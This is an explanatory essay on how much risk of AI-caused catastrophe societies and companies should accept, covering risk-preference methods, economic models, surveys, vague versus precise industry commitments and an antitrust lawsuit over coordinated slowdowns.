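In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from people's behaviour how much risk they would tolerate. He assumed that society had settled by trial and error on a roughly acceptable balance of risks and benefits, so accident statistics would show that balance. He compared the risk of death per hour from various activities with their economic benefits. For similar benefits, people seemed to accept about a thousand times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones.

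The method treats whatever people put up with as acceptable to them, even if they don't know about the risk or can't avoid it. This assumption fails badly for AI, because a person who gives up chatbots loses their help without changing the risk. Using a chatbot therefore reveals almost nothing about how much risk someone would accept. In a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, described by SmarterArticles, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them helpful. The method would wrongly conclude that many people accept that risk in exchange for the help.

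A company's behaviour is more informative, because its decisions do affect the risk. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) judges Anthropic by its new policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström calls this wholly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely capable AI, in which case the waiting periods would add 84 days in total. Anthropic describes the waiting period as an experiment and a first small step, so it is weak evidence of how long the company would ultimately be willing to wait.

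### Asking directly

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested the alternative of asking people directly. They had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. For each one, participants could say that the present risk was acceptable, that it could be higher, or that the activity would have to be some number of times safer. They considered most of the present risks too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. But they were willing to accept more risk from activities they considered more beneficial.

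The sample was small and unrepresentative, and participants give up nothing by demanding that an activity be ten times safer. But the format would suit AI quite well, because people can say "a hundred times safer" without handling tiny probabilities. Researchers would also need to ask participants to estimate the present risk, because two people who both said "a hundred times safer" could have very different limits in mind.

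Researchers later used the same general approach to study AI, but did not ask participants for a limit. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), participants rated short statements such as "AI raises living standards" on six-point scales for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value. These ratings can show how people weigh risks against benefits, but a risk rating of 4 is not a probability that a regulator could use.

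### Trading growth against extinction

Economists can instead calculate how much risk a society ought to accept, given what people value. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual chance of extinction. Society can use the AI for as long as it likes and then switch it off for good, which ends both the growth and the danger.

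Another year of AI is worthwhile if the gain exceeds the expected loss. Measured in years of consumption, the gain is 10% and the loss is 1% of the value of a year of life. Society should therefore stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption:

1% × 10 = 10%

Jones starts with a value of six, so taking the risk is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival is worth more in comparison. In one common version of the model, a year of life is worth 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption relative to today. That value reaches ten after 40 years, when consumption has grown about 55-fold. The total chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%.

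If extra consumption loses its appeal faster, the value of a year of life may instead be 7c − 1. This reaches ten when consumption is only 57% higher than today, after about four and a half years and a total risk of roughly 4%. With the same danger and growth, changing only the assumption about how much people enjoy additional wealth lowers the acceptable risk from 33% to 4%. Jones also finds that society should accept considerably more risk if AI would lengthen people's lives.

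Other models estimate how much people should give up to avoid the danger. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to eliminate an immediate 10% risk of extinction. With higher values of one parameter, the planner would refuse to build the technology or give up almost everything to avoid the risk. These results help show which assumptions matter, but they don't show that any actual person has agreed to such a trade-off.

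### Wording and tiny probabilities

Survey answers about extinction are sensitive to wording. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), included three versions of the question. The median answer was 5% for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. It was 10% when the question specified humans' inability to control AI as the cause, although this narrower event should not be more likely than the broader one. Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance above 10%, according to IFLScience.

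Different researchers answered each version. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, says in its *FAQ* that it assigned the questions at random, so the versions can be compared fairly. Random assignment doesn't address an objection from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, who says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions presuppose an existential danger. He declined to take part, and if others declined for the same reason, the results would lean towards concern.

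People's estimates of AI risk can also change within an evening. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard book event before and after Soares argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%. Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. The respondents were volunteers at a talk with an alarming title, but the results suggest that a survey of risk limits should give participants time and opposing arguments before recording an answer.

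The lowest answer Kestin and Soares offered was "Under 5%", and the slider in the 2024 questionnaire moved in steps of 1%, so neither could record Russell's limit. A person who would accept a 4% chance of extinction and one who would accept 1 in 100 million would both tick "Under 5%", although the first tolerates four million times as much risk. A usable survey would need options that decrease by powers of ten, perhaps shown beside familiar risks of similar size.

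*The psychology of existential risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) found that more people judged extinction uniquely bad when a question prompted them to consider its long-term consequences. A survey that mentions only the immediate deaths might therefore lead people to accept more risk than one that also mentions those consequences.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Jake Gold (2026) objects to putting any number on the risk of extinction from AI. Gold argues that a figure from a senior researcher sounds more expert than it is, because nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction or built a record of predicting one. This criticism is reasonable for estimates but applies less to limits, which people can set without forecasting anything.

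### Whose consent counts

Russell told AFP that governments were letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", according to Business Recorder's *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. Unlike the risk of skiing, the risk of extinction is involuntary. If Starr was even roughly right about involuntary risks, the public's limit would be far stricter than the one a founder sets for a venture that might make them rich. The experts in the Delphi study judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI's risks, but assigned most of the responsibility for reducing them to developers and governments.

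Companies have done little to seek the public's agreement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no evidence that Google DeepMind, for example, had asked the public what levels of risk are acceptable. Amodei writes that society "must have a say", and slower development would allow more time for that. But a national poll would not be enough. Public First asked Americans whether their country should risk falling behind, and people in other countries would share the danger but little of the advantage.

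Even a perfect worldwide survey wouldn't settle how to combine the answers. Suppose 60% of people would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction and 40% would accept no more than 1 in a million. A majority vote would expose more than 3 billion people to a thousand times the risk they had agreed to. Requiring everyone's agreement would avoid this, but some people would accept no risk at all, and any one of them could block a technology that might save many lives. Some people would then die of diseases that AI could have cured, without having consented to the delay.

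Limits on each individual's risk, such as Britain's upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the public, don't solve the problem. An AI system with that yearly chance of killing everyone would be exactly at the limit for each person, but it would cause an expected 800,000 deaths a year. It could also prevent all future generations from existing, and they can't be surveyed.

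## Whether vague agreement helps or harms coordination

People who can't agree on how much risk to accept can usually agree that it shouldn't be too much. Some scholars think this vague agreement is a sensible way to start working together. Others think it mostly hides the disagreement and makes it harder to deal with later.

### Two developers and three possible texts

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, are negotiating a joint promise. Alder would stop work on a model that carried a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and Birch would stop at 0.01%. The promise could set the limit at 0.01%, set it at 1%, or require only that the risk be "acceptably low". Later, each company builds a model that both companies judge to carry a 0.1% yearly chance.

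| Text | Who signs | What happens at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 0.01% | Birch only | Birch stops. Alder continues and breaks no promise, because it never signed. |
| Limit of 1% | Both, if Birch will put up with it | Alder continues with the agreement's blessing. Birch stops alone and loses business, or lowers its own standard. |
| "Acceptably low" | Both | Alder continues, Birch stops, and both claim to comply. |

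Alder and Birch both sign the vague text, and Birch doesn't have to endorse a limit it thinks reckless. But Alder continues with its 0.1% model under all three texts, so the vague text doesn't prevent anything in this case.

The choice of text matters more when a model is more dangerous. Suppose Alder's next model carries a 2% risk, and investors want Alder to raise its limit to 3%. If Alder had signed the text with the 1% limit, releasing the model would be a public breach. Under the vague text, Alder could raise its limit privately and still claim to have kept its word.

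A vague agreement can still help if it includes a more specific commitment, such as having the companies test each other's models. Suppose Birch's testers find that a model Alder estimated to carry a 0.1% risk actually carries about 2%. Alder would then have to stop under its own limit, and it might never have accepted the testing if the agreement had required a limit of 0.01%.

### The case for leaving the limit open

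People can often act together without sharing their reasons. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Sunstein observed that participants in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. One judge might order a refund for a faulty kettle because keeping the money would be unfair, and another because refunds make sellers more careful. Sunstein thought such agreements help keep society stable and let people who differ show each other respect.

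Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy, where researchers worried about present harms often seemed to be rivals of those worried about far more advanced systems. They argued that such agreements suit urgent problems where the underlying disputes are unlikely to be resolved soon. Both groups could support norms against careless publication of research, for example, one because criminals might use it and the other because of the long-term danger. If the groups quarrelled in public, policymakers might dismiss them all as interest groups. Stix and Maas cite the scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists stayed largely in agreement on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting the systems.

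Limits on AI risk seem to meet both conditions. Estimates of the risk are too poor to settle the argument, and companies release new models every few months. But Sunstein emphasises cases where people who disagree about an abstraction agree on something more specific. Signatories to the summit texts do the reverse. They agree on the abstraction, that severe risks must not become intolerable, but may disagree about every actual model. Alder and Birch would be closer to Sunstein's idea if they agreed that any model with expert-level virology skills needs a certain filter, even if they never agreed on a probability.

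Diplomacy offers a closer precedent for the summit wording. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) describes how negotiators often make a controversial provision vague or optional, or add caveats. They hope a weak provision will at least achieve something. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States "acknowledged" the view of Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait that there was one China, without endorsing it. The wording helped Washington and Beijing begin repairing their relations. The UN Security Council had less success with Resolution 242, which it adopted unanimously in 1967. The resolution called on Israel to withdraw from "territories occupied" in that year's war but did not specify whether this meant all of them, and governments have argued about its meaning ever since.

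The ambiguity over Taiwan has lasted partly because neither government has had to settle the underlying question, whereas an AI company has to decide what "acceptable" means every time it releases a model.

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow, a legal economist at Harvard, explained when open-ended wording is worth having. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, sets out what is allowed before anyone acts. A standard, such as a ban on driving too fast, leaves much of that for a court to decide afterwards, when it applies the standard to a case. Writing a rule takes more effort, because someone must decide in advance what is allowed, perhaps for cases that never arise. But a standard is harder to use, because drivers have to guess what it means and courts have to work it out again each time. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often in much the same form, while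 standards suit rare or varied ones.

Suppose, using invented figures, that working out a sound numerical limit for AI models costs $20 million, and that applying a loose standard costs $500,000 more per release than checking a model against the limit. If the industry releases 60 models a year, the savings cover the cost of the limit after 40 releases, or eight months. But if the technology changes so fast that experts must recalculate the limit every six months, each version covers only 30 releases and saves $15 million, so the loose standard is cheaper.

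The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar case for waiting in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). It calls capability thresholds an effective compromise for now, and says risk thresholds could offer a more direct basis for decisions once there are reliable ways to estimate risk.

Kaplow assumes that someone other than the driver decides whether the driver went too fast. Under the companies' Seoul commitments, each developer judges its own model. Court rulings also accumulate, so over the years a standard becomes almost as definite as a rule. Birch and everyone else learn very little from Alder's private decisions about what is acceptable. The European Commission could gradually give "acceptable" a clearer meaning by ruling on companies' justifications, but only if it published its reasoning.

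### The case against

Critics of vague wording worry first about false assurance. Someone who hears that the leading developers have promised to avoid intolerable risks may imagine a limit like Birch's. If Alder's limit is 1%, that person underestimates the risk Alder permits by a factor of 100. A legislator who made the same mistake would see less need for a legal limit. This harm is plausible but largely unmeasured, though the headlines about "red lines" after Seoul show how easily people can mistake a vague promise for a definite one.

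Vague commitments are also hard to check. Linos and Pegram compare a duty to destroy 1,000 tons of a dangerous chemical with a duty to destroy "substantial quantities" of it. A government that destroys 500 tons has clearly broken the first promise, but it can dispute whether it has broken the second. Vagueness also hurts those who do more than they must. Birch may be a hundred times stricter than Alder, but it can't easily prove this to customers or regulators when both companies describe their risks as acceptably low.

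As a result, Birch bears the disadvantages of its caution and gets little credit for it. Anterola and colleagues argue that when companies' thresholds are impossible to compare or audit, one company can move faster than its competitors while claiming to have made similar commitments. The competitors then face pressure to match it. If Alder and Birch each run one model at their own limit, and the risks are independent, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1.01%. If Birch adopts Alder's reading of "acceptably low", the chance rises to about 1.99% without any change to the agreement's wording.

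Birch would feel this pressure under a 1% limit too, so vague wording doesn't create it, but vague wording does let Birch give in without embarrassment. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, citing competition, and people noticed because the promise had been definite.

Stix and Maas share some of these concerns. They warn that an agreement can break down suddenly if it skips the underlying dispute, because nobody knows where its limits lie. Agreeing too early can also end a conversation that would have led to something better. For example, Alder and Birch might have settled on 0.1% if they had talked for another month. Stix and Maas regard agreement on broad principles alone as a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", because it discourages people from arguing about the principles and still gives them nothing specific to do. Their example of an overly broad principle is that developers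 should ensure responsible AI development. They would prefer something like a certification scheme with named safety tests.

### What flexible wording did to governments

It is hard to tell whether an agreement's wording affects behaviour, because negotiators save flexible language for the provisions that governments least want to carry out. When governments then ignore those provisions, the wording may not be the reason. Linos and Pegram studied the Paris Principles of 1991 because the drafters had little chance to choose wording in this way. The Principles set out how countries should design national human rights institutions, which are independent agencies that may handle complaints and advise on laws. A handful of participants who did not represent governments took three days to decide what to include, with very limited information. The UN General Assembly adopted the result in 1993 without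 weakening it.

The Principles recommend some safeguards firmly, with words such as "shall", recommend others flexibly, with words such as "may", and omit some that earlier institutions had. Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 safeguards the institutions in 107 countries had. They also checked that the three groups of safeguards had been similar beforehand in how common they were, how controversial they were at the meeting and how highly experts rated them.

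In a summary for Good Authority, a political science website, the researchers reported that the probability of a country adopting a safeguard rose from 55% to 74% if the Principles recommended it firmly. If they recommended it flexibly, the probability stayed the same or fell. When Chile set up an institution without the power to hear individual complaints, which most such institutions in Latin America have, the responsible minister pointed out that the Principles did not make this power indispensable.

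Linos and Pegram suggest that governments with limited freedom to act concentrate on the tasks that outsiders can check and neglect the rest. Authoritarian governments may have cut back on the flexibly worded safeguards. This finding is more tentative because it compares institutions set up before and after the agreement, in countries that may have differed in other ways. The study measured what the institutions' founding documents allowed, and an institution with every safeguard on paper could still be useless in practice.

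The theory is an imperfect match for AI. Linos and Pegram count vagueness, options and caveats together as flexibility, but their clearest examples are options, such as a provision that an institution "may" hear complaints. The companies' promise at Seoul was firm in form but vague in its most important term. Still, what happened afterward fits the theory fairly well. Many companies completed the checkable task of publishing a framework, but most did much less to explain how they had chosen their thresholds. This could also be because publishing a document is easier than justifying a number.

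### When a vague message helps

The best experimental evidence in favour of vagueness comes from Agranov and Schotter's *Ignorance Is Bliss* (2012), a study of 279 students at New York University. In the basic game, two players tried to choose the same meeting place in New York without talking to each other. The options were the Empire State Building and the less famous AXA building. If the players chose differently, they usually got nothing. If they met, their rewards depended on a number, x, which the computer drew at random and described to both of them.

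When x was 2, each player earned 9 tokens at either building. When x was 1, one player earned 5 and the other 8 at the Empire State Building, and the amounts were reversed at the AXA building. When x was 3, the amounts were 13 and 10. The players therefore had reason to prefer different buildings when x was 1 or 3.

| What the computer announced | How often both players chose the Empire State Building |
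|---|---|
| "x is 1" (unequal rewards) | 33% |
| "x is 2" (equal rewards) | 81% |
| "x is 3" (unequal rewards) | 41% |
| "x is 1, 2 or 3" | 69%, rising to 78% in the last five rounds |
| "x is low" (used for 1, 2 and 3) | 57% in the first 15 rounds, 74% in the last five |

Players often failed to meet when they knew exactly who would gain more. Players who heard only a range could each expect to earn 9 tokens on average, so they stopped worrying about fairness and went to the famous building. Some students discovered this tactic themselves when they made the announcements. Of the 34 whose strategies the researchers could classify, half hid the unequal rewards. Their groups earned an average of 449 tokens, compared with 375 for the groups of students whose messages revealed them.

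This supports the idea that blurring a conflict of interest can help people who want to cooperate. But the benefit disappeared when Agranov and Schotter changed the numbers slightly, so that the average rewards were about 8.3 tokens for one player and 8.8 for the other. Alder and Birch have a much more obvious conflict, since a loose reading of their agreement favours Alder, and both know it.

The experiment was also vague about who would gain, whereas "acceptably low" is vague about what the signatories have to do. The players knew exactly what their two choices were. A closer parallel in AI would be an agreement that requires a specific test before every release without specifying which company will find it more expensive.

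The word "low" also worked well only after the players had learned what it meant by seeing the computer reveal x at the end of each round. It produced little or no improvement over exact announcements in the first 15 rounds, and by the last five it was no longer vague. By contrast, a company that releases a model without incident doesn't find out whether the chance of catastrophe was 1% or 0.01%.

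### When the danger point is uncertain

Other experiments are often relevant to discussions of thresholds, but they test a different kind of lack of clarity. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played a game in 40 groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost a large sum. Before contributing, the players proposed a group total and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

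In some groups, the players knew they needed 150 chips and would each lose €15 if they fell short. In others, the loss was uncertain (€10 to €20), the number of chips needed was uncertain (100 to 200), or both were.

| | Everything known | Loss uncertain | Danger point uncertain | Both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that avoided disaster | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average total proposed | 152 | 149 | 166 | 167 |
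| Average total pledged | 147 | 144 | 158 | 155 |
| Average total contributed | 151 | 156 | 77 | 80 |

The incentives explain the collapse. When everyone knows that the group needs 150 chips and each player is giving 15, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15. When the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the ordinary payment. The chip costs €1, so the buyer loses money on it, even though it is worth €2 to the ten players together.

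A little uncertainty doesn't have this effect. With the payoffs above, an expensive chip stays worth buying as long as the danger point is known to within a range of about 16 chips, such as 142 to 158. Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether cooperation changes at such a dividing line in a follow-up paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, and found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty around it. Estimates of AI risk differ so much that the industry is probably well past any comparable line.

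The experiments don't show that AI companies need a precise agreement. The players were uncertain about a danger point set by nature, or by a spinning wheel that stood in for it, and nothing they wrote could change where that point was. The signatories of a vague text, by contrast, can remove the vagueness by choosing a number. The failed groups also used precise language. Their players proposed exact totals and pledged exact numbers of chips, but most then gave less than they had pledged. When only the danger point was uncertain, 82% of players gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98% kept or exceeded their pledges when they knew where it was.

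AI agreements have both problems, and writing "0.01%" into the Seoul commitments would solve only one. Alder could agree to that limit and still be tempted to exceed it, because one company's restraint would reduce the total risk by an uncertain and perhaps small amount.

Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted trade with countries outside it, so staying out became expensive. Pollution rules for oil tankers used technical standards that became more attractive to each country as others adopted them. For AI, a regulator could exclude from its market any model that met a specified test for danger but lacked specified safeguards. The threshold would be artificial, but companies would know where it was and what would happen if they crossed it. The EU can already restrict models, but companies don't know at what level of risk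 it would do so.

Vague warnings may still do some good. Even in the groups that failed, players bought nearly 80 chips on average, although they were predicted to buy none if they acted purely out of self-interest. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reviews such experiments and reports that people cooperate more when they face an uncertain danger point than when there is no danger point. A statement like the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that catastrophe was possible but set no limit, could also help modestly.

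### A common minimum with stricter private limits

Without adopting the same limit, Alder and Birch could still agree that neither will exceed 1%, and Birch could keep its private limit of 0.01%. Alder would then break its word if it drifted to 3%, and Birch could show that it was stricter than the public limit. Anterola and colleagues propose this kind of arrangement for capability thresholds, together with a shared way of measuring whether a model has crossed them. For cyberattacks, they suggest a series of steps, starting with a model that can complete a simulated attack on a company network and ending with one that can break into well-defended systems without help. Two companies could then agree on safeguards for the lower steps while still arguing about the higher ones, which is much closer to what Sunstein had in mind.

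The danger is that companies could come to treat the shared minimum as the norm. Birch's investors could ask why it turns away business to stay within a 0.01% risk limit when the industry has agreed that 1% is safe enough. Nobody can currently enforce a shared minimum, either. Anterola and colleagues point out that an enforcer would need access to companies' data on how often their vetting admits the wrong customers and how often users evade their monitoring.

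### Published limits that differ

Alternatively, each company could publish its own limit. Alder would announce 1% and Birch 0.01%. This removes the false assurance and gives Birch credit for its caution. It is also easier to negotiate than a common limit, since no company has to give up its position.

Alder may not want to publish its limit, however, because a company that admits to accepting a 1% chance of catastrophe will get worse headlines than a rival that says nothing. The companies would probably have to publish at the same time or under a legal duty. Their limits would also need to cover the same kind of catastrophe over the same period, and all be counted either per model or per company. Even then, a published limit means little without a published risk estimate to compare it with, since Alder could announce a limit of 0.01% and then judge every model it builds to be just below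 it.

### A vague promise with a deadline

Signatories can also agree on a principle now and promise to fill in the details by a certain date. This approach worked well at least once, when governments accepted only general duties to protect the ozone layer in the Vienna Convention of 1985 and then agreed on specific cuts in the Montreal Protocol two years later. On climate, governments took 18 years to adopt a temperature limit after promising to prevent "dangerous" interference. Wording can't explain the whole difference, because far more of the economy depended on fossil fuels than on the chemicals that damaged ozone.

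The two Seoul texts were a small trial of the same approach. Many of the companies, which had a firm deadline, published frameworks, but the ministers had only an "ambition" and agreed on no threshold.

Much depends on what happens if the signatories miss the deadline. If nothing happens, Alder has an incentive to stall, because the vague text suits it. If a limit of 0.01% takes effect automatically, the incentive to stall shifts to Birch, and Alder would have refused to sign. With a compromise default such as 0.1%, the companies would just have the same argument earlier, when they choose the default. The deadline puts pressure on both companies only if missing it hurts both, for example because neither may release a more capable model until they agree. But an agreement between two competitors to hold back their products could create a legal problem.

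### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American antitrust law lets each company decide alone how fast to develop AI, but it restricts agreements between competitors. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

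According to the complaint, most of the coordination happened in public on one day. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly agreed. The plaintiffs say the coordination began in July, when senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The signatories asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research.

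According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to what they call the "shortcut" of collective restraint. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own for safety, or to companies asking Congress, the White House or a federal agency for regulation. Their lead attorney argues that AI could "kill us all" if private deals between powerful companies control its safety.

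Plaintiffs in an antitrust case have to prove that there was an agreement, and courts don't usually treat similar behaviour or similar public statements as enough. Four executives who endorse a slower pace in general terms have agreed on less than four who sign a schedule, so companies that fear a lawsuit have another reason to keep their shared commitments vague.

A good motive may not protect a more definite agreement from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument. A shared technical standard would be easier to defend, since American courts have generally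 been more tolerant of private safety standards that rest on expert judgement and a fair procedure.

The intermediate options therefore carry different legal risks. If Alder and Birch each set and publish their own risk limit, they look least like they are colluding. A common minimum is fairly safe if a regulator imposes it, and riskier if the companies negotiate it privately. Agreeing to halt releases until they settle on a number would be the riskiest option, although it is also the most likely to make them settle.

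Amodei anticipated the problem in his essay. He wanted the government to mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Regulators could also publish guidance on which discussions the government was unlikely to challenge, but this would not stop lawsuits from private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who brought the September lawsuit.
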